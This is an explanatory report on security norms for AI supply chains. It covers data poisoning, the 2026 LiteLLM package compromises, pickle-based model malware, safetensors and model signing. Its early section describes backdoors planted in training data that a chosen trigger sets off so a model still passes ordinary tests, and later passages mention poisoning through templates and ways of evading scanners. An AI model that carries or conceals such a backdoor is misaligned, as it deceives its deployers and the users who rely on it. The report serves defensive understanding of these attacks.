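# Shared security norms for AI supply chains: how industry, researchers and regulators try to agree on them

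## What an AI supply chain is and who sets security norms for it

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services that an organisation uses to build and run an AI system. Few organisations make all of these themselves. A company that offers a chatbot usually gets its model from one supplier, its programming libraries from many others and its computing time from a cloud provider, and those suppliers have their own suppliers. A flaw or a planted attack at one point can reach everyone further down the chain, so companies, researchers and government agencies have begun to write security norms, which are shared expectations of what each party should do. These norms may be voluntary, contractual or legal.

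The six-part definition comes from guidance that eight national cyber agencies issued in March 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote the first version. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States then helped revise it. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes the joint text as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance covers infrastructure and hardware in only one short chapter, noting that most of the risks there mirror those of conventional systems.

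### The six components and their risks

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples among them to change how the model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a chosen trigger sets off, so the model still passes ordinary tests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of planted examples poisoned models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), although the larger models had trained on about twenty times as much clean text. This makes it less likely that a large volume of training data will protect a model by itself, but the result may not hold for the biggest commercial models, which are far larger than those tested.

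Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers, which are stored in files that anyone with access can copy and run. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually from a model hub such as Hugging Face, a website where people publish models and datasets. Some file formats can also carry program code, which runs when a user loads the file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for this or related faults. Public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them, in more than 5,000 projects, and over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face itself used flagged models. A flag does not prove malicious intent, and a line of code that names a model may never run. Still, the researchers found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from in any of the recurring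 patterns of use they extracted.

In an AI supply chain, software means the frameworks, libraries and tools around the model. According to NCSC-NZ and its partners, attackers compromised a published AI library in 2024, and people who installed it unknowingly installed a cryptocurrency miner too.

Infrastructure is the servers, storage and networks on which the system runs. It tends to fail in ordinary ways, such as when an operator leaves a model server without authentication. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), an intruder can then use up expensive computing time, steal or poison the model and, with some tools, run any code on the machine. The most important hardware is the GPUs and other specialised accelerator chips that do the arithmetic. A flaw in these chips' drivers or firmware gives an attacker another way in.

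Third-party services range from storing a dataset to running a customer's entire AI system. An attacker who breaks into the provider can also gain access to the customer, and the two may each have assumed the other was responsible for preventing this.

Some policy texts use "AI supply chain" to mean the supply of the physical goods AI depends on. The European Union joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative, in June 2026. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), uses "AI and supply chain security" to mean secure supplies of silicon. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* likewise describes US policy on the AI supply chain as running from the mining of critical minerals through chip fabrication to computing infrastructure. These texts focus largely on whether the goods will arrive. The security norms discussed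 here mainly concern the digital parts of the supply chain, and whether users can trust the components they have received.

### One chatbot and the parties behind it

An invented example gives an idea of the numbers involved. A hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. It hires a software firm, which downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on a small specialised dataset. The hospital is then the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and it depends on all of these:

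| Component | What the chatbot uses | Parties behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text for the original model; questions and answers about medicines for the fine-tuning | Authors and website owners; firms that collect and label text; the publisher of a drug database; the pharmacists who write the answers |
| Model | A compressed copy of an open-weight model | The company that trained the original; the volunteer who compressed and uploaded the copy; the model hub |
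| Software | A training framework, a model server, a filter for unsafe answers | The maintainers of each project and of everything it builds on; the registry that distributes the packages |
| Infrastructure | Rented servers and storage | The cloud provider |
| Hardware | GPUs in the provider's data centre | The chip designer, which also writes the drivers; the chip factory; the server manufacturer |
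| Third-party services | Fine-tuning and support, a link to patient records, monitoring | The software firm; the supplier of the records system; the monitoring company |

Maintainers are the people or groups who look after an open-source project, often without pay.

Real systems also depend on several suppliers. Elangovan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, describe Med-Pal, a medication chatbot from Singapore. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,100 questions and answers written by experienced pharmacists, who drew on a proprietary drug database and public leaflets. The best of the five models came from the French company Mistral. The fine-tuning ran on a single Nvidia graphics card, and a ready-made library, llm-guard, screens both the questions and the replies. A model this small can run on the hospital's own machine,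 so the hospital may not need a cloud provider, but it still depends on the other suppliers. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* describes another prototype, which interviews patients before they see a doctor and uses Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The invented hospital has contracts with perhaps three of the parties in the table, and it may not know that the volunteer exists. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which American hospitals and their suppliers wrote together, reports that healthcare organisations often cannot see which AI components reach them through subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source projects. It also reports that some vendors use one-sided contracts to push the risk back onto the hospital.

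### What AI adds to an ordinary software supply chain

Long chains of suppliers are not new in software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in an AI system, and counted 11,508 packages that these projects pull in. Each line of code that a builder chooses directly brings in nearly four more that the builder did not choose, a ratio that would not surprise a software engineer. The set is representative and does not describe any one company's system.

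The model creates a new difficulty because its behaviour comes from data rather than from written instructions that an engineer can read, as in an ordinary program. The hospital's engineers can open the weights file, but it contains billions of numbers, and they cannot tell by inspection alone whether a certain phrase makes the chatbot recommend the wrong dose.

They also cannot repeat the training and compare the results. With ordinary software, an outsider can do a reproducible build, which means compiling the same source code in the same environment. This should produce an identical file, so any difference reveals tampering. But two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, because tiny variations in the order and rounding of calculations accumulate over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate the consequence with an attacker who takes over a legitimate training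 cluster and plants a backdoor in the model. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, publishes the model with its usual credentials. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to model files so that the hospital can confirm who published them and that nobody has altered them since, but the poisoned model passes both checks.

This is in tension with the March guidance, in which NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend reproducible builds for models, followed by a checksum (a short fingerprint of a file). If Cesarano and Monperrus are right, the method can cover repeatable steps, such as preparing the data or converting the finished file to another format, but not the training itself. For training, the user has to rely on provenance, the record of where a component came from and what happened to it along the way, and therefore has to trust whoever kept that record.

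Models are also built from other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it reuses another model's weights and changes them by further training, compression or merging, but not if it only shares the architecture or code. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives to a single IBM model. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. A merged model has several parents and may inherit a fault from any of them.

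The lack of such records became a clear problem in December 2023. The Stanford Internet Observatory had found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, and recommended that developers withdraw models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list those models automatically, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. For ordinary software, the usual remedy is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components. An SBOM for AI, or AIBOM, also covers models and datasets, and the G7 countries have drawn up minimum elements for one. Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that this is enough, because such documents describe single items and do not link them across organisations.

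### Industry, researchers and regulators

Companies and maintainers have most of the information and control. The developer knows what went into the training data. The hub decides which files it scans and what warnings it shows, and a framework's maintainers decide whether it runs code from a downloaded model by default. That default probably matters a good deal, since Nguyen and colleagues found developers relying on permissive default settings or switching off the safeguards. But developers also have reasons not to disclose where a model came from. Data licences may forbid disclosure, the training method may be a trade secret, and an admission may bring a lawsuit. Deployers such as the hospital are part of industry too. They know how the system is used and can refuse to buy it, though they often know little about the supply chain beyond their direct supplier.

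Researchers find flaws, test defences and measure whatever is public, but they cannot see private code or contracts. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations and other actors. They warn that private deals are missing and that coverage is densest around the large model developers, where their search began. The best-connected tenth of companies account for roughly 80% of the recorded ties between companies. This figure counts relationships, not sales, but it suggests that a norm would spread widely if a few dozen firms adopted it and would struggle if those firms declined.

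"Regulators" loosely refers to several kinds of public bodies. Legislatures and market regulators can compel disclosure and fine those who refuse. Government purchasing offices can make security a condition of sale. National cyber agencies mostly advise, drawing on what they learn about attacks across many industries and, in some cases, from intelligence work. All of them depend on industry and researchers for technical detail.

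Industry, researchers and regulators each need information that the others have, and there are established ways to share it. In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it before making it public. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a trusted body through which members of an industry exchange reports of threats and incidents. A norm also needs a host body, an organisation that brings the parties together and maintains the text.

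### Guidance, specification, standard, law

A norm can take four forms. One is voluntary guidance, which anyone may ignore. Examples include the March 2026 text, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry coalition that partners with government. According to the guide's disclaimer, its use is "neither required nor guarantees compliance" with any law.

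Industry specifications, written by companies and open-source groups, are more exact. They define what a file must contain or how a process must run, and software can often check whether the file or process complies. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) discusses SLSA, which sets graded levels of protection for the process that turns source code into finished software, and CycloneDX, an SBOM format that its makers have extended to AI.

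A formal standard is a text adopted by a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), under its rules for consensus and voting. Law is the only form that binds people who never agreed to it. Formal standards and law can work closely together. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU has cited for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law.

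Texts move between these forms. A standards body can turn a government's code of practice into a standard, as ETSI did with a British code for AI. A law can set a broad duty and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. Guidance can refer readers to a specification, as the March text does by listing CycloneDX among its further reading. Guidance can also be written into a contract, which binds the two parties without legislation. The health guide includes sample clauses for this purpose.

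The Australian Signals Directorate published the agencies' own text on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026, by then with seven partners. The update kept much the same structure. According to the Directorate's summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the main additions are instructions for organisations to revise their risk management, to quarantine and test outside data before use, and to test whether models perform as expected.

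The joint 2026 version differs from the original in two other ways. The original, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), cited surveys in which about 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak and about 25% had suffered data poisoning. The joint version replaces these percentages with "the majority" and "several organisations". The agencies give no reason for the change, but readers should probably not rely on the old figures. The joint version is also firmer on bills of materials. Both versions describe AIBOMs as emerging and likely to help in future, but the joint version also tells organisations to "require and maintain" an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documentation.

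"Require" is still only advice. The agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise, based on its own risk assessment, and the text provides for no inspections or penalties. Its force depends on buyers, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* says the advice should inform the questions and requirements that organisations put to their vendors. If the hospital's contract requires an AIBOM, the software firm must provide one, but the guidance alone gives the hospital no claim on the firm or on the company that trained the original model.

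## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 and the case for shared norms

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies through a single interface. The computers that run it therefore often hold access keys for several AI services. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The attackers had got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used to check their software. Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies, was among the victims. The attack spread through several organisations, none of which could see its full path, so the case is a useful test of whether AI supply chains need shared norms.

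### From the scanner to Mercor

The scanner was Trivy, a free tool maintained by the security company Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automation in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also took over a companion tool by moving 76 of its 77 version labels to point at malicious code, so systems that requested a version they had used for years received that code instead. The malware collected credentials before the normal scan ran, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua's team removed the malicious files about three hours later,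 but the attackers got back in and published more on 22 March.

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, scans and publishes each release, did not specify a fixed version of the scanner Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), an account of the incident by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, names two more causes: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and the long-lived credentials for publishing releases were stored there. The malicious scanner could therefore read them.

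The attackers then bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software. The first upload came at 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company, a LiteLLM user, made the first report to PyPI. The LiteLLM owner's account then closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, and FutureSearch concluded that the attackers probably controlled the account. The discovery was partly luck. According to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), the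 malware was noticed because a bug in it crashed a machine, and it could otherwise have gone undetected for much longer. PyPI quarantined the package, and the two malicious versions were gone by 16:00 UTC.

The circulating figures for the exposure differ a good deal:

| Source | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
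| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The FutureSearch count comes from public download records, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) helped to circulate it. The last row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and is probably the most reliable, since PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. PyPI also times the first user report at 79 minutes after the upload, which is hard to reconcile with the package being gone after 40. The two download counts imply fairly similar rates, about 1,000 downloads a minute over the shorter window and 800 over the longer one. Neither count measures the number of victims, because a single build server may download the same package many times a day.

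Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach to Fortune and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Researchers have linked the attack to a group called TeamPCP. A different gang, Lapsus$, claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, but this is unconfirmed, and it is unclear how the gang would have obtained the data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people.

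The figure of "thousands" comes from Mercor, which has some reason to stress how many other companies were affected. The security company G DATA (2026) wrote in August that the names of the affected companies had only just become known, through a report by another security firm, CloudSEK. For about five months, then, customers of those companies might not have known of the exposure unless the companies told them.

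### What each party could see and prevent

| Party | What it could see | What it could have prevented alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aqua Security (scanner maintainer) | The February intrusion; from 19 March, the malicious releases | Probably the whole sequence, by replacing every credential on 1 March |
| LiteLLM | Its own pipeline settings; Aqua's public warnings; a scan that looked normal | The malicious releases, by fixing the scanner's version or keeping publishing credentials out of its reach |
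| PyPI (package registry) | Two uploads with valid credentials; later, 13 user reports | Not the theft of the credentials; faster action would have cut the number of downloads |
| Mercor (deployer) | Which version of LiteLLM it had installed, if it kept records | Probably its own infection, by installing only versions it had already checked |
| Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic (AI companies) | Their contracts with Mercor and the data they shared; probably not Mercor's use of LiteLLM | Not the breach, but they could have limited what Mercor held |

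Aqua Security, LiteLLM and Mercor could each have protected Mercor on their own. The AI companies were in the weakest position because they were two or three suppliers away from the fault.

Aqua Security published safe versions and guidance on 20 March, including advice to replace any credentials that the malicious scanner might have reached. Four days later, the attackers used LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Changing them quickly might have stopped the attack, but a public post only helps those who read it in time. Information-sharing centres exist partly to deliver such warnings faster.

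A lock file, which records the exact versions that a program uses and a checksum for each, was a simple defence for deployers. Many did not use one, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version. The official LiteLLM container image, which packages the software with everything it needs, had fixed versions and was unaffected.

However, a library's lock file does not protect other organisations that install the library. FutureSearch points out that a new installation gets the latest version of LiteLLM that the library permits, regardless of the version in the lock file. It found 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which permitted a malicious version. The true exposure was wider, because the count leaves out packages that depend on those packages.

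PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses any version less than, say, three days old. In March this would have fully protected a user. But a cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait, and in this case a company found it after installing it. If everyone waited, finding malware would be left to the researchers who scan new uploads, and PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day on top of new versions of existing ones.

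### Why suppliers may spend too little on security

The economic case for shared norms starts from the claims that buyers cannot judge how secure their suppliers are and that suppliers do not bear most of the loss when something goes wrong.

A company choosing a library can compare features and price, but it cannot easily find out whether the maintainers replace leaked keys. Even where a project's build settings are public, few buyers will read them for hundreds of packages. Careful suppliers therefore look much like careless ones to buyers, and gain few extra customers by being careful.

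*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal, a British company that runs innovation programmes, and the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports a multiple-choice survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. They answered it before a workshop on AI supply chains that the two held in September 2025, ahead of the LiteLLM attack. Of the respondents, 78% (apparently 14 people) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% (apparently five) said it had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems.

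The sample was very small, consisted of people who had agreed to attend a workshop on the subject, and included the Oxford centre itself, so the percentages are weak evidence about companies in general. But the respondents came from organisations such as Microsoft, Cisco, Lloyds Banking Group and BAE Systems. If people there cannot see their whole supply chain, a small firm probably cannot either.

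The study's discussion is more useful than its numbers. Plexal and the Oxford centre report that assurance from suppliers is hard to get because there are too few agreed metrics and standards, and that providers and users share little responsibility for the risk. They also list build pipelines as a "grey zone", because pipelines fetch packages from public registries automatically and several teams or vendors may maintain the same one. That is close to what went wrong at LiteLLM. Their proposals include regulatory, financial and reputational incentives, and possibly a role for insurance, but they did not test whether any of these would work.

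An example with invented figures illustrates the second claim. Suppose a maintainer spends $50,000 a year hardening its release process, and this cuts the yearly chance of a compromise from 2% to 0.5%. Each party's expected yearly saving is then 1.5% of what a compromise would cost it.

| Who saves | Loss in a compromise | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | $200,000 | $3,000 |
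| One user | $20,000 | $300 |
| All 2,000 users | $40 million | $600,000 |

Spending $50,000 on hardening saves an expected $603,000 across all parties, but only $3,000 for the maintainer. A maintainer that considers only its own finances will therefore not spend the money, even if it understands the risk perfectly. Hardening would pay for itself only if the maintainer faced a loss of at least about $3.3 million.

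The users could cover the cost for $25 each, a twelfth of what each would save. But a user who pays nothing gets the same release, so each has a reason to let the others pay, and none can easily check that the money made a difference. Making the maintainer liable would not fully solve the problem either, since a small project cannot pay $40 million. Leaving users to protect themselves is no cheaper, because $25 covers well under an hour of an engineer's time per year.

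The result depends heavily on how well hardening works. If hardening cut the chance only from 2% to 1.9%, the total saving would be about $40,000 and the spending would be a waste. With the full cut to 0.5%, the spending is worthwhile for any project with more than about 160 such users.

The real case partly fits the argument. The more than 40,000 people in the class action against Mercor had no say in its choice of software. Mercor also suffered, losing Meta's business at least for a time. But by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The talks might not lead to a deal, and the valuation might have been higher without the breach, but investors do not seem to have treated the breach as ruinous.

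Aqua Security's paid products were unharmed. The company built them separately and added new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. Users of the free version had no such delay or review unless they set one up themselves. There may be technical reasons for this arrangement, but it would also make sense if suppliers focus their security spending on the products customers pay for.

### Were the norms missing, or did people ignore them?

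A good objection to all this is that writing more norms will not help people who do not follow the ones they have. None of the main repairs that LiteLLM made or planned after March was a new idea. Dholakia and Jaff list fixed versions for tools, separate environments for each stage of the pipeline, short-lived credentials and a waiting period before upgrades. PyPI already offered Trusted Publishers, which replace long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones.

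A second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, strengthens the objection. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by the company's security director and one of its engineers, traces the attack to a master key that staff had accidentally published in a file in May. They removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October an attacker used the key to take control of the company's code repositories and make the official pipeline publish a malicious release, which stayed on PyPI for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads. It also reports that Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. The October attacker remains unidentified.

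Nobody needs a new standard to know that an exposed key should be revoked. Deployers also neglect basic precautions. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) described a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations open to the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

The objection is largely right about the content of the norms, but it is weaker as an argument against having shared norms at all, because it does not explain why people fail to adopt good practices. For suppliers, the worked example gives one reason, and the work of switching systems is another. LiteLLM ran its pipeline on CircleCI, which is not among the platforms that PyPI lists as supporting Trusted Publishers. To use that safer system, LiteLLM had to move its publishing elsewhere, and it did so only after the attack.

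Incentives explain the deployers' behaviour less well. A company that installs the newest version of everything is risking its own passwords, and it could stop with little effort. Habit and default settings are more likely causes, so a rule that applies to everyone, or a safer default, may achieve more than advice. Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required anyone who publishes a package to use two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. A similar rule against long-lived publishing keys would have made the March uploads much harder. It would also create work for thousands of maintainers, many of them unpaid, and PyPI's own security staff depend on outside funding.

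There is no settled practice for when to install updates. A cooldown, or waiting period before installing a new release, protects users from malicious releases but can delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises users to combine it with vulnerability scanning and let security updates through early. AI makes the delay more dangerous. LiteLLM (2026) announced in October that it would release fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry first, because attackers with AI agents can turn a public fix into an attack before users have upgraded. Users without early access stay exposed until the public release. A supplier deciding this alone has little reason to consider users who are not its customers, so an agreed rule could add something new here.

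The October attack also shows the limits of rules that outsiders can check. In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, so a record of where each release was built could have exposed the fakes. In October the pipeline itself "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a check of its origin would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers can no longer steal one, but this would not stop an attacker who controls the pipeline.

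LiteLLM had required an account locked to a physical device in its office to approve each release, a rule that might have helped. According to Jensen and Wang, staff had relaxed it the week of the compromise to speed up releases, letting any two engineers approve one, and the attacker held stolen credentials for more than one engineer. They add that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway. Still, a buyer who had asked about approvals two weeks earlier would probably have heard about the locked device, and an annual security questionnaire would have missed the change.

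## Safe file formats and signatures for AI models

Buyers can check the model files they receive more easily than they can check how a supplier approves its releases. Industry has written two norms for model files that rely on buyers being able to make these checks. One replaces pickle, a file format that can run code on the user's machine, with safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of them. The other sets out how publishers sign their models and how users check the signatures. Safetensors has become the default format on Hugging Face, while signing seems to have spread much less.

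### From pickle to safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to files, and PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, has long used it to save weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. When a program loads the file, an interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions. Some create a number or a list. Others fetch a function by name from any Python library on the machine and call it with arguments that the file supplies. Legitimate files use this to rebuild complicated objects. But an attacker can write a file that fetches a function that runs operating-system commands and passes it a command to download malware. The command runs while the model loads.

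The danger of pickle files has been public knowledge since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker controls the machine.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a header in JSON, a common text format, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file contains only the weights, stored as numbers, so there is no code for a program to run when it reads the file.

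PyTorch offers a defence that keeps the pickle format, a restricted loader that lets a file call only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that held only pickle models, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the restricted loader would block. PyTorch made this loader the default in November 2024, but some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, switch it off so that their own models will load.

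The other defence is a scanner, which reads the instructions without carrying them out and flags suspicious ones. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PickleScan and found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, including all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. People who see that many false alarms may well start to ignore the warnings.

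Scanners also miss attacks. Qin and colleagues found an attack in which a model file first edits one of Python's lookup tables so that a harmless-looking code number later fetches a dangerous function. PickleScan flagged these files, but another scanner missed them all and a third could not process them. The team's own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The team also built the benchmark, so DITTO may do worse against attackers who have studied it.

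### The safetensors audit

Hugging Face wanted an outside review before it made safetensors a default, so it arranged one with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits examined the code for a week in March 2023. Their report, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings, including three of medium severity and none of high severity.

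The most notable finding was that anyone could append extra data to a safetensors file and the library would still accept it. An attacker could use this to make a file that one program reads as a safetensors model and another reads as a different model in a different format. A security team might then inspect the harmless model while the production system ran the other.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that the developers fixed this problem and that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. That seems fair for the library. But the announcement does not mention that the auditors found a way to run code through the separate tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors, a flaw whose severity they left undetermined. The tool probably has to open the old pickle file to convert it, so whoever does the conversion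 takes the risk that later users avoid.

The auditors also advised Hugging Face to drop JSON in the long term, because programs can read ambiguous JSON differently. Three years later, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) still describes a JSON header, now with a limit of 100 MB.

### How Hugging Face changed the default

Hugging Face runs the largest model hub and maintains transformers, a library many developers use to load models from it. It could therefore influence both what people publish and what they load. At first, transformers loaded the safetensors copy of a model only if the user had separately installed the safetensors library. After the audit, Hugging Face began installing that library along with transformers, and it planned to make safetensors the format for saving models a few months later.

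By April 2026 Hugging Face described safetensors as the default format for distributing models across its hub. That month it transferred the project's trademark, code and governance to a neutral host, the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work.

Hugging Face also tried optional conversion for older models. Its tool makes a safetensors copy of a model and sends it to the owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), 83.5% of these requests remained unmerged.

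Two studies have measured how much pickle is left on Hugging Face. Both looked at repositories with roughly 1,000 or more downloads a month:

| Study | Repositories counted | Share containing pickle files |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 of any age, in March 2025 | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 created between July 2025 and June 2026 | 9.3% |

The 45% and 9% figures, from a little over a year apart, can't be compared directly because the second study left out older repositories, which probably hold most of the pickle files. The second study does suggest that people who publish a new model now seldom choose pickle. Part of the reason is GGUF, a format for compressed models that also holds only data.

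Large companies still publish new pickle files. Qin and colleagues found examples from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. These files are presumably harmless, but users who want them must keep using software that opens pickle files.

Neither study shows how often people load a pickle file, since many repositories hold the same model in both formats. Safetensors also does not secure the separate program files that come with some models. The transformers library's trust_remote_code option controls whether these files run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that most developers have not adopted safeguards of this kind because they worry about compatibility.

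### How model signing works

Safetensors prevents a weights file from running code, but an attacker can still change the numbers in it or publish a model under somebody else's name. Signing addresses both problems. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a specification for it called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. The procedure, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and the makers of the software describe it, has five steps:

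1. **Hash each file.** The publisher's software computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every file in the model. These include the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. Changing even one number in a file changes its hash.
2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** The manifest names every file and gives its hash, so one signature can cover the whole model.
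3. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The signature goes in a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged.
4. **Record the signature in a public log.** The log accepts new entries but nobody can alter or delete old ones. A company can therefore watch it for signatures that someone else has made in its name.
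5. **Verify before loading.** The user tells the software which publisher to expect. The software checks that the signature came from that publisher, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, the check fails.

The publisher can sign with its own long-lived key or use a free service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. This leaves no permanent signing key for an attacker to steal. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its release in 2021, presumably nearly all for ordinary software. According to PyPI's *Model Signing*, the public log in step 4 belongs to Sigstore, so a publisher that uses its own key may skip that step.

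Verification protects against impostors only if the user enters the right name. An impostor can register a name one letter away from a famous company's and sign a model with it. If a user copies that name from the impostor's page, the check will succeed.

The manifest also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Many models come with a template, which is text that the software wraps around each user's question. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that works when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole release prevents the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

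A harder problem is that many people run a compressed copy of a model. In the invented example of the hospital chatbot, the company that trained the model may have signed it, but that signature does not cover the smaller version that a volunteer made and the hospital uses. The volunteer can sign the smaller version, but that proves only who it came from. To check whether it is a faithful copy, somebody would have to compress the original again and compare the two files.

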